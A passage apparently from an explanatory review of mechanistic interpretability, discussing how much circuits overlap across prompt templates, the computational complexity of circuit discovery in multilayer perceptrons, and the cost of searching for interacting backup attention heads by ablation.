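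In small models trained on code, the average overlap between circuits for different templates was between 0.21 and 0.45. Each circuit contained about 5 per cent of the edges, so random circuits would overlap by about 0.03. Wu and colleagues also tested models trained to have few non-zero weights. In the sparsest models, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the models may have been reusing more of the same edges across tasks.

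Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing the prompts, which seems to conflict with this result. But they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. Two datasets with a similar mix of templates can give similar averages even if no single prompt uses the average circuit. More examples would then make the average more precise without showing how the network handles any one template. Finding a separate circuit for each template avoids this problem, but the number of possible templates is unlimited, and Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task.

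### Limits on computation

Finding the right set of units can be hard even without noise. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem for an experimenter who knows every weight of a multilayer perceptron and can run it exactly. Multilayer perceptrons are simple layered networks that also form part of transformers.

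| Problem, for a given input | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find at most k units that reproduce the output alone | NP-complete |
| Find at most k units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| Find at most k units whose activations, copied from another run, produce that run's output | NP-complete |
| Check that removing any k or fewer of a given set of units leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete |
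| Find a set that reproduces the output, and one unit that this set cannot lose | solvable in polynomial time |

No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem of reproducing the output on every possible input is in a class thought to be harder still. For the first three problems, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out, under standard assumptions, fast algorithms that always find a set within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or as close to the smallest in percentage terms as one likes.

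The ablation problem remains computationally hard even when k is small and the network is shallow. Specifying five heads out of 1,024 takes only 44 bits of information, but checking every set of five would take about 9 trillion ablations. The compressed-sensing method is fast because it relies on additivity as well as sparsity. If effects add up, the five heads that do the most damage together are also the five that do the most damage individually, so there is no need to search combinations. The hard cases are networks in which units interact, as backup units do.

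The last problem in the table is easy because the set need not be small. The full network reproduces its own output, and a network with no units generally does not. If the experimenter removes units in any fixed order, the output must therefore change at some step. The units left just before that step form a sufficient set, and removing the next unit makes it insufficient. Adolfi and colleagues argue that common search methods, which go through components one at a time and remove each one if the behaviour barely changes, effectively solve this easier problem. The circuits they find can therefore contain many superfluous units, which may help explain why results vary with the task and the settings.

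These results are for the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also note that the NP-complete problems can be translated into logical satisfiability problems, which have good practical solvers.

Checking for backups becomes feasible when the list of candidates is short. An experimenter could use random ablation to select ten heads and then test all 1,024 combinations of them, which takes about as many runs as ablating every head in Llama 3.1 8B once. This would reveal every interaction among the ten but miss any backup outside the list. Random ablation is especially likely to leave backups off the list when the ablation rate is low.
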